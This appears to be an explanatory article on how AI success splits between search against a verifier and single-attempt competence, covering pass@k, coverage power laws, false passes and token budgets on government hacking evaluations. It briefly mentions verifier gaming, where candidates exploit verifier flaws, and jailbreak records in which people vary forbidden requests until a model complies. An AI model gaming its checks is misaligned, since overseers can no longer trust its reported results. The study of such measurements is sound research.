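# How much AI capability comes from search against a verifier, and how much from model competence

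## Attempts, verifiers and model competence

An AI model can get a hard problem right because it is likely to produce a correct answer, or because it produces a great many answers and a checker picks out one that works. Suppose that in one system, a model writes a correct proof of a theorem about once in a thousand tries, and a perfect checker rejects the rest. In a second system, the model writes a correct proof on the first try. Both systems can be said to solve the problem, but only the second still works without the checker. The first would leave its user with a thousand proofs, perhaps one of them correct, and no way to tell which.

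Most leading systems rely on both search and the model's own competence, so the useful question about any success is how much each contributed. Answering it requires a few terms and one formula.

### The terms and the formula

An *attempt* is one complete candidate answer, proof or program from a model; papers often call it a sample. An attempt can be long. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model repair faults in real software and counted its entire exchange with the editing tools as one attempt. A *verifier* is whatever accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. The *search budget* is what a system spends on attempts and checks for one problem, measured in attempts, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), money or time.

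*Competence* is a model's ability to solve a problem in a single attempt. The *per-attempt success rate*, p, measures it as the probability that one attempt at a given problem is correct. This rate depends on both the model and the problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) includes three short programming exercises on which the same model had a p of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The rate also depends on the prompt, the tools the model may use and how long its answer may be.

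From p follows the chance that a batch of attempts contains a correct one. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds, which the literature calls *pass@k*, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the first system above, p = 0.001, so one attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time. A hundred attempts include at least one success 9.5% of the time, and a thousand do so 63% of the time. A thousand attempts yield one correct proof on average, but some batches of a thousand contain two or three and 37% contain none. A 95% chance of at least one success requires about 3,000 attempts.

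The formula assumes that the attempts do not influence one another, and it counts a success whenever at least one of them is correct, whether or not anyone could identify it. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score one would get if an oracle picked the best of the k attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against running one program on n test cases and treating the cases as n attempts, because that measures how the program performs on varied inputs rather than pass@k.

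Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a batch of attempts. Chen and colleagues make n attempts, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. The obvious shortcut is to put c/n in place of p in 1 − (1 − p)^k, but the result is too low on average. The curve flattens as p grows, so a lucky batch raises the estimate by less than an equally unlucky one lowers it. With one success in 200 attempts, the shortcut gives 39% for pass@100, while the first method gives 50%, because exactly half of the possible groups of 100 include the success.

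*Coverage* is the share of a set of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. Brown and colleagues treat it as the score a system would get with a perfect verifier, and they distinguish it from the system's ability to identify the correct attempt. They also note that any model that gives every possible text a non-zero probability would reach full coverage with unlimited attempts. So the claim that a model "can solve" a problem means very little unless it specifies how many attempts are allowed.

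Real verifiers make two kinds of mistakes. If a verifier rejects a correct candidate, the system wastes an attempt but can make another. A *false pass*, where the verifier accepts a wrong candidate, is worse because the search stops and the system reports a success.

### What each kind of verifier can get wrong

The strictest verifiers in use are formal proof checkers, and the best known among mathematicians is Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by software, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A candidate proof that skips a step fails this check. AI models now routinely translate ordinary written proofs into formal ones.

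Lean cannot confirm that a formal statement means what its writer intended, a limit described in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks just like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all zero. This error would soon be noticed because the statement cannot be proved. A system free to prove or refute it would refute it in one line and would seem to have disproved Fermat's Last Theorem. An error that makes the formal statement easier than the intended theorem is harder to notice, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the easier statement.

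A formal statement can take a lot of work to read. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. A checked proof may also prove something other than the intended theorem. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a flaw that could let its core accept a proof of a false statement, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). For AI proofs that nobody has reviewed, the manual recommends writing the intended statement in a trusted file beforehand, then running several independently written checkers on the proof. These gaps are narrower than those in every other kind of verifier.

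Tests are the usual verifier for programs. The test suite runs a candidate on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so passing shows only that the program works on those inputs. A sorting program that drops repeated items will pass every test whose lists have no repeats. Chen and colleagues' exercises came with an average of 7.7 tests each, so errors like this could easily go undetected. An answer key is the simplest test, and it can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Brown and colleagues found a grade-school arithmetic problem whose official answer was wrong. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, describe how a rule that compares text marks "120 minutes" wrong because the key has "2 hours".

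In engineering and optimisation, the verifier is often a simulator or formula that returns a score, where higher (or lower) is better. The score may be noisy, or the simulator may leave out physics that matters. Even an exact score may measure something slightly different from what people want, such as a program's speed on one machine rather than its speed in general. A score also doesn't determine when the task is done, so defining a success rate requires choosing a threshold, such as the best published result, and p depends on that threshold.

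When a task has no proof, test or formula for checking answers, a system can use a learned judge, which is a model trained or prompted to evaluate them. V and colleagues divide learned judges into outcome reward models, which score only the final answer, and process reward models, which score each step. Some judges output only a number, while others write a critique first. An ordinary language model can also act as a judge if given a suitable prompt. All of these judges can learn cues that merely correlated with correctness in their training data, and then give higher scores for a confident tone or a familiar layout. A judge may also miss the same errors as the model it is judging. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses extra computation to improve the judge, through finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria. Repeated evaluation averages out random errors but does much less to correct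 errors the judge makes every time.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

Search is useful only if checking an answer takes little work. Checking is often much easier than solving. Filling in a sudoku takes an hour of trial and error, but confirming that the finished grid obeys the rules takes a minute. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Other tasks are about as hard to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Some are harder to check than to do, since anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it does people any good takes years.

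Model competence saves the most money when checking is expensive. A system that keeps trying until an attempt passes needs 1/p attempts on average, so its expected cost is the combined price of one attempt and one check, divided by p. If p is 0.001, an attempt costs 10 cents and a check costs 1 cent, the expected cost is 110 dollars. If each check instead takes an hour of a specialist's time at 100 dollars, the expected cost rises to 100,100 dollars, while a model that gets the problem right on the first attempt costs 100 dollars and 10 cents.

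People can also make a task easier to check than to solve by doing some work in advance. Wei's examples are answer keys for competition mathematics and test suites for programming. Once someone has written them, checking each solution takes almost no effort.

Wei draws "verifier's law" from the asymmetry. Under this law, the ease of training AI to do a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks real quality, and the verifier can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

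"Law" is a strong word for this. Wei offers no way to measure the proportion, and the main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, nearly all of them easy to verify. But Wei also remarks that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify tasks to compare against. A task that seems easy to verify may also be easy to verify only in part. One of Wei's examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build but which any layperson can quickly see is working. A layperson can see that the visible features work, but not whether the site will withstand an attacker, because that depends on every input anyone might send it. The law is most persuasive for tasks where the check covers everything people want.

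### Where the search happens

The most visible kind of search runs across attempts. In *independent sampling*, the simplest form, the model makes each attempt without seeing the others, and the verifier picks the best. The pass@k formula describes this case. In *guided search*, earlier candidates and their scores shape later ones. The system may show the model its failed attempts and ask for another, keep a population of good programs and have the model vary them, or build a tree of partial solutions and prune the weak branches. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) models the first of these methods as a kind of updating, which starts from the model's unaided guesses and uses feedback on each failure to shift the odds for the next attempt. The attempts are therefore no longer independent, and p changes during the search.

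Search also happens within a single attempt. Reasoning models write a long chain of working before they answer, and the chain often contains false starts. According to *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025), a model writes "wait" where it has detected a possible error and "alternatively" where it switches approaches. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) calls this in-context search and illustrates the need for it with a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution takes only a few sentences and uses no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it, because its first step makes sense only to someone who already knows how the argument ends. Textbooks print only the finished argument, and a model that learned only from finished arguments would have to produce one without exploring first.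 If a model can write out the exploration, it can try things, notice that they fail and back up.

A model that succeeds at its first attempt may have tried and dropped twenty ideas during that attempt, acting as its own verifier. It may have used more tokens than a system that made fifty short attempts, so counting attempts can understate how much it searched.

Finally, search against a verifier can happen during training, before anyone poses the problem. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model makes many attempts at practice problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that an automatic verifier marked correct. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes an older version of the idea in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. A search procedure looked ahead by calling a move-proposing network thousands of times, which produced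 stronger play than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the stronger play directly, put the improved network back into the search, and repeated the cycle.

In chess, a model's skill can depend on a large amount of search done before it plays. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, an engine that searches through possible continuations, to value every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion valuations and took about 8,864 days of engine time. They then trained a network to predict the values. The network plays the legal move it rates highest, with no explicit search. It is skilled, but it learned that skill from the results of Stockfish's search.

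On this view, the difference between search and skill is largely whether the search was done during training or at the time of use. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes the same distinction: training produces a general policy stored in the model's weights, while search at the time of use optimises for one problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that which is cheaper depends partly on the number of problems. If 10 million dollars of extra training saves 1,000 dollars of search on each problem, it pays for itself after 10,000 problems, but it would not be worth the money for a single conjecture.

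When the search happens also determines which problems need a verifier. Search at the time of use needs one for the problem being solved, while search during training needs one only for the practice problems. What the model learns from them may carry over to problems that are hard to check, though how far is an empirical question.

Other open questions include how fast success grows with the number of attempts, how much of the gain survives when the verifier errs, and whether guided search beats independent sampling on the same budget. It is also unclear whether RLVR gives a model abilities that its *base model*, the model before that training, lacked, or mostly makes rare successes common. Another question is why heavy search so often ends in *verifier gaming*, where a candidate scores well by exploiting a flaw in the verifier. The answers affect how to divide the credit for the AI discoveries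 of 2025 and 2026, where a claim is hard to judge unless it names the model, the budget, the verifier and the baseline. They also affect forecasts of automated research, since many research results, like the effects of a diet, are harder to verify than a sudoku solution.

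## How success grows with the number of independent attempts

With a perfect verifier, a system's success rate equals its coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. How fast coverage rises with more attempts depends more on how many problems the model almost never solves than on its average success rate on a single attempt.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

The standard measurements come from a 2024 study in which Brown and colleagues had language models make 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder competition mathematics (MATH), competition mathematics stated in Lean (MiniF2F-MATH) and programming contests (CodeContests). The main models were Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. On a fifth set, the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct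 made up to 250 attempts per bug.

Coverage rose on all five. On 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% (126 problems) at 10,000. DeepSeek's model repaired 15.9% of the software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming contests. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, but later researchers have reused the records because they include so many attempts.

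Brown and colleagues found that an "exponentiated power law" fitted most of the curves:

coverage ≈ exp(−s · k^(−t))

Here s and t are positive constants fitted for each model and set of problems. As k grows, k^(−t) shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%. Once coverage is high, the share of problems still unsolved is close to the power law s · k^(−t), so each tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by about the same factor. The fit was poor in places, most obviously on MiniF2F-MATH. For the Llama and Gemma models, coverage also grew by roughly equal steps with each tenfold increase in attempts, though this growth must slow before coverage reaches 100%.

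### Why the average falls so slowly

Power-law improvement is much slower than the formula for a single problem suggests. In that formula, the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, because each attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, calculate from the 2024 records that 27% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at the MATH problems were correct. If p had been 0.27 on every problem, the chance of failing all 100 attempts at any given problem would have been less than one in a trillion. In fact, 17% of the problems were still unsolved after 100 attempts.

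Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the discrepancy in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They looked at the results of Pythia, a family of small research models, on each of the 128 MATH problems separately. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, but the average followed a power law because p varied enormously between problems, and a few problems with a tiny p came to dominate the average.

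After k attempts at each problem in a mixed set, the model has almost certainly solved those whose per-attempt success rate p is well above 1/k, and almost certainly hasn't solved those with p well below 1/k. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. After 100 attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below 1%, and after 10,000 they are mostly those with p below 0.01%. How quickly the average failure rate falls depends on how quickly problems become rarer as p approaches 0.

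### The calculation for a Beta distribution

The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how p varies, because it covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two adjustable numbers, a and b. Its density at p is

p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A small a puts many problems close to p = 0, and a small b puts many close to p = 1. The average of p is a/(a + b).

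The failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only changes the exponent b − 1 to b + k − 1, so the integral is another Beta constant:

failure rate = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b) = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · [Γ(b + k) / Γ(a + b + k)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large k, the last ratio is close to k^(−a), so the failure rate falls roughly as k^(−a). b affects only the constant that multiplies k^(−a).

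Each failed attempt is evidence that the problem is hard, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed. Under the Beta distribution, problems still unsolved after j attempts have an average p of a/(a + b + j).

With a = 0.3 and b = 1, the average p is 0.23. The table compares this spread with a set where p is 0.23 on every problem.

| Attempts | Unsolved, p spread as Beta(0.3, 1) | Unsolved, p = 0.23 on every problem |
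|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 22.5% | almost none |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | almost none |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | almost none |

From 10 attempts onwards, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the failures, because 10^(−0.3) is almost exactly one half. In general, as Bay and Yearick point out, halving the failures takes 2^(1/a) times as many attempts. That factor is 2 when a is 1, 4 when a is 0.5 and 10 when a is 0.3. At a = 0.3, each further halving therefore takes nine new attempts for every one already made.

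The power law also holds for distributions other than the Beta. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent t when the density of p near zero behaves like p^(t−1), and that, under mild conditions, only such densities produce one. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same exponent in a few lines by substituting z = pk in the integral. If hard problems become rare fast enough as p approaches 0, failures fall faster than any power of k, a case that *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also works out. Schaeffer and colleagues found a real example in records of jailbreaking, where people try variations on a forbidden request until a model complies. Most models followed a power law, but Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the budget, so it had no very hard requests to slow the average down.

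The exponent partly reflects competence. For Pythia on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents that rose steadily from 0.19 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.37 for the 12-billion-parameter model. Once coverage is high, halving the failures takes about 36 times as many attempts with an exponent of 0.19, and about 6.5 times as many with 0.37. So the larger models in this family started higher and also gained more from each extra attempt.

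The power law also reflects the choice of problems. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty and researchers are more likely to report a neat pattern. The exponent may differ on another set of problems. A power law is also of little use for predicting success on a single open conjecture, which has only one p for a given model and set-up. The number of attempts needed is about 1/p, and coverage on other problems gives only indirect evidence of p.

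### Estimating and predicting coverage

Chen and colleagues' estimator of pass@k is right on average because any k of the n recorded attempts are a fair batch of k, and the formula averages over every such batch. It works only when k is no larger than n, and it is noisy when k is close to n. When k equals n, there is just one batch, so the estimate for a problem is 0 if every attempt failed and 1 otherwise, even if only one lucky attempt in 10,000 succeeded.

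Researchers have usually predicted coverage at a k larger than n by computing pass@k for small k, plotting the results on logarithmic axes and extending a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why this goes wrong. The points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent. Some are much noisier than others, but ordinary regression weights them equally. The line can also predict coverage above 100%.

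The most serious trouble is that results at small k may not show how the curve behaves at large k. Suppose the true failure rate after k attempts is 0.95/k + 0.05/k^0.2, where the first term describes ordinary problems and the second a small group of very hard ones. Between 1 and 10 attempts, the failure rate falls from 100% to 12.7%, and the first term accounts for nearly all of the drop. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes predicts that 0.03% of problems will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts. The true figure is 0.8%, about thirty times as high.

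Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how p varies between problems. They assume that each problem's p comes from a Beta distribution and that the number of successes on the problem then follows a binomial distribution, like heads in a series of coin tosses, so the success counts follow a beta-binomial distribution. They choose the Beta parameters a and b that make the observed counts most likely, then use the fitted distribution to calculate pass@k for any k. They treat a problem with no successes in 20 attempts as evidence that its p is small, but not as proof that it is zero.

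The method also gives each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts, because easy problems provide almost no information about coverage at large k. In one simulation, half the problems had a p of 0.3 and half were impossible. When attempts were spread evenly, impossible problems could not be distinguished from hard ones, and the predicted coverage was too high. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved problems corrected the overestimate much sooner.

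Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on records of 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and jailbreaking. Using 10,000 attempts in total, or fewer than 100 per problem on average, they predicted coverage at up to 1,000 attempts per problem. Their predictions were the closest to the truth across the models and datasets, and for some models the squared error was less than a tenth of the older methods' error. Still, this is an extrapolation of one or two orders of magnitude, and the records cannot measure a p much below 1 in 10,000. A Beta distribution may also have the wrong shape near zero, and more data would not fix that. The method also doesn't apply to systems that learn from their failed attempts, because p then changes between attempts.

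### What more attempts cannot do

More attempts don't help if p is zero, and help very little if p is close to zero. Every Pythia model failed every CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, although Pythia-160M reached 57% coverage on MATH. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training. Bay and Yearick show that coverage levels off at the share of problems where p is above zero.

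No experiment can establish that p is exactly zero. After ten thousand straight failures on one problem, p could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, and there would be no way to tell a p of one in a million from zero. The difference stops mattering in practice once p is small enough, because at 10 cents an attempt, a p of one in a billion means that one success costs 100 million dollars on average.

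Coverage can also rise through lucky guesses. On GSM8K and MATH, an attempt counts as correct if its final answer matches the key, even if the working is wrong. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guess has p = 0.001, and 10,000 guesses will include the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. Guessing probably explains part of Pythia-160M's rise in coverage on MATH, where a single attempt succeeded only 0.27% of the time and many answers are small whole numbers.

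Brown and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the working behind 105 correct GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The working was valid in over 90% of them. Of the 15 answers to problems with a p of at most 10%, 11 had valid working, one did not, and three were for the problem with the wrong official answer. This is reassuring about GSM8K, but guesses would make up a larger share of the successes on problems where a correct answer turns up once in thousands of attempts. Guessing isn't a concern with Lean proofs, because the checker examines the whole argument.

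Attempts can be independent without being varied. Bay and Yearick examined five runs of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems, with 256 attempts per problem in each run. The success rate on a given problem varied little more between runs than chance would produce, so the formula (1 − p)^k holds for a single problem. Yet the 256 answers to a typical problem were only about as varied as a set of 13 equally common answers. All the attempts come from the same model with the same prompt, so they share the model's weaknesses. If the model doesn't produce the construction that a proof needs in thousands of attempts, the next attempt will probably lack it too. Changing the prompt or the model may help more than another thousand attempts because it changes p.

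### Current models and agent tasks

Most 2026 measurements vary the number of tokens an agent may use rather than the number of short answers it gives. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. It can use extra tokens in series, on one longer attempt, or in parallel, on several separate attempts. The formulas above describe only the parallel case. A longer attempt raises p itself, because the agent has time to explore and correct its mistakes.

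The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published several of these measurements. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, agents had up to 50 million tokens per attempt at hacking tasks. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, and newer models gained more than older ones. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, so tests with a low cap had been missing successes that were cheap to obtain.

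The pattern also holds for some tasks other than hacking, but not all. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two sets of software tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work by running code or testing an attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, adds that the gains depend partly on whether the test lets a model revise its solution.

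These smooth curves have a similar explanation to the one for repeated attempts. AISI found that the number of tokens needed to solve a task grows with the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. Each larger token budget therefore makes another group of tasks solvable. If the tasks are spread fairly evenly across these scales, the average success rate rises in equal steps, even though each task has a fairly definite threshold.

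Longer tasks also show that splitting tokens among separate attempts can be less effective than using them all in one. "The Last Ones" is AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Thirty separate attempts of 1 million tokens each would use as many tokens, but p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, was effectively zero at that length.

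Results from this simulation also separate the effect of the token budget from that of the model. At a fixed 10 million tokens, AISI found that the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Across the seven models tested on this and a second simulation, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. More capable models also gain more from extra tokens. A later chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* shows GPT-4o flattening early, while Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply past 1 million tokens and complete all 32 steps in their best runs.

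The choice of token budget therefore changes how capable a model appears. One measure of ability is the longest task, in the time it takes a person, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, this rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. In another evaluation, AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens because without it the models solved too many tasks for this measure to be calculated.

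*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared extending one attempt with starting new ones, using four agent systems on four benchmarks and budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It scored solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because a batch ten times as large as another is ten times as likely to contain the best solution. A single long session can gain faster than this for a while, but its progress eventually slows, and starting fresh sessions becomes the better use of tokens. The point at which this happened varied by system and task.

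Adding independent agents also brings diminishing returns. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 100 agents on 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and fast code for graphics chips, and kept the best result. The gains from adding independent agents soon levelled off. Ten teams of ten, with agents working together within each team, did better than 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The independent agents' results were of low average quality, and picking the best of 100 could not make up for it.

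## What an imperfect verifier does to repeated attempts

A thousand attempts may well include a correct answer, but a system usually returns only one, so it has to choose among the attempts. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, its error rate limits the system's accuracy, no matter how many attempts the system makes.

### The accuracy ceiling

Take a system that keeps attempting one problem until an attempt passes the verifier, then returns that attempt. Let s be the chance that a correct candidate passes and f the chance that a wrong one does. An attempt is correct and passes with probability ps. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The share of passing attempts that are correct is therefore

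accuracy = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The probability that a passing answer is correct does not depend on the number of attempts, k. An answer that passes on the thousandth attempt is exactly as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first.

Suppose p = 0.001 and s = 1. Out of 100,000 attempts, about 100 are correct, and all of them pass. Wrong attempts outnumber correct ones by 999 to 1, so if f is 1%, a verifier that catches 99% of errors still passes about 999 wrong attempts, and only about 9% of the attempts that pass are correct. If f is 0.01%, about 10 wrong attempts pass, and about 91% of the attempts that pass are correct.

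The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an attempt is correct are p to 1 − p before the check, and passing multiplies them by s/f. When p is small, a harder problem that cuts p to a tenth requires f to fall to about a tenth as well to give the same accuracy. Making the model ten times as likely to succeed raises the accuracy about as much as cutting f to a tenth.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that, with a limited number of attempts, the chance of returning a correct answer is the ceiling multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes. False passes reduce this chance by at most k × f, the number of attempts times the false-pass rate. If f is 0.01%, the reduction is at most one percentage point over 100 attempts, but after 10,000 attempts the system has reached its ceiling. A small trial can therefore miss flaws that make a verifier fail in a large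 search.

Rejecting correct answers also does more harm once f is above zero, because each extra attempt is another chance to accept a wrong answer. Halving s then halves the odds that the returned answer is correct.

### Weak models and incomplete tests

The best-known measurements of the ceiling come from programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests of two sets of short exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier. They counted a program as correct if it also passed the much larger test suites HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Most models made at least 200 attempts at each HumanEval exercise and 50 at each MBPP exercise. One exercise is to return the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also wrongly converted every number to an integer, but the program passed the original tests because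 they contained only integers.

The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. This relationship was close to linear across several families of models. This means a weak model can never catch up with a strong one by resampling if the accuracy of its passing programs is lower than the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt. Many of the weaker models were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

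The tests were better at catching weak models' errors. Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs and found that f, the share of wrong programs that pass, rose from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A value of f measured on one model may therefore be far too low for a better one. A strong model's passing programs can still be correct more often, because it writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model has p = 0.1 and f = 1.5%, while a strong one has p = 0.87 and f = 31%. Then 88% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, compared with 96% of the strong model's.

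Although k doesn't affect accuracy on a single problem, it does across a set of problems, because those that need many attempts are mostly hard ones, with a low p and so a low ceiling. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to re-mark mathematics solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts judged 28% of these solutions wrong on problems where one passed within two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Language-model judges found about a quarter to a half as many errors.

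If false passes do harm, it can be better to stop early even when attempts are free. Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program, 0 if no program passed, and a penalty for a false pass. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined.

A simplified version of the paper's calculation for Llama 3.1 8B shows why. About 58% of the exercises are easy, and the model has an 87% chance of solving them on each attempt. The rest are hard, and its chance is 13%. A quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. On the first attempt, a correct pass is about five times as likely as a false one. If that attempt fails the tests, the exercise is probably hard, and a correct pass on the second attempt is only 1.4 times as likely as a false one. After two failures, a correct pass is only 0.7 times as likely as a false one. If a false pass loses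 as many points as a correct answer earns, the system should therefore stop after two attempts. When the penalty is 10 points, the paper's calculation puts the best limit at zero attempts for almost all the models.

Most of this effect came from exercises whose original tests were poor, so better tests would raise the ceiling. The best number of attempts was much higher for some model families, and the researchers could not identify why. The models are now old, but the condition for a weak model to catch up applies to any pair of models whose passing answers are equally likely to be returned.

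People wrote the tests in that study, and Stroebl and colleagues left open what would happen if models wrote them. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 agent tasks, then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions. GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, its verifiers accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. Treating these averages as s and 1 − f gives an s/f of about 12. At that ratio, a p of 50% would give an accuracy of 93%, but a p of 0.1% would give only about 1.2%. The invalid solutions were constructed for the benchmark, so f could differ for errors that models make naturally.

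In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, about 90% of wrong rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, valid or not, a pattern not visible in the averages. More attempts don't help with such a verifier. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because the model had left a harmless query off its list of permitted operations. The model's own trial solutions had left out the same query. Verifiers supplied with established benchmarks also had faults. Yin and colleagues had to drop 45 of their original 267 tasks, 35 of them because a program counted skipped tests as passes.

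### Choosing without a perfect check

The gap between coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answers measures how much accuracy a system loses by choosing badly. In the table, the MATH figures come from Iyengar and the rest come from *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. Terminal-Bench V2 consists of long command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues.

| Problems and attempts | Method of choosing | One attempt | Chosen answer | Coverage |
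|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, up to 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Majority vote | 27% | about 43% | 98% |
| Terminal-Bench V2, 5 attempts by GPT-5.5 | Model judge | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 1 attempt by each of 3 models | Model judge | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The judge captured 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench, while the majority vote captured about 22% on MATH.

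A majority vote returns the most common final answer, so it needs no verifier. It can succeed even when p is well below one half, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. But if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, extra attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong one. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) found in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* that voting was no more accurate with 10,000 attempts than with 50 on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Voting also requires answers that can be matched, so it doesn't work for long proofs or most programs.

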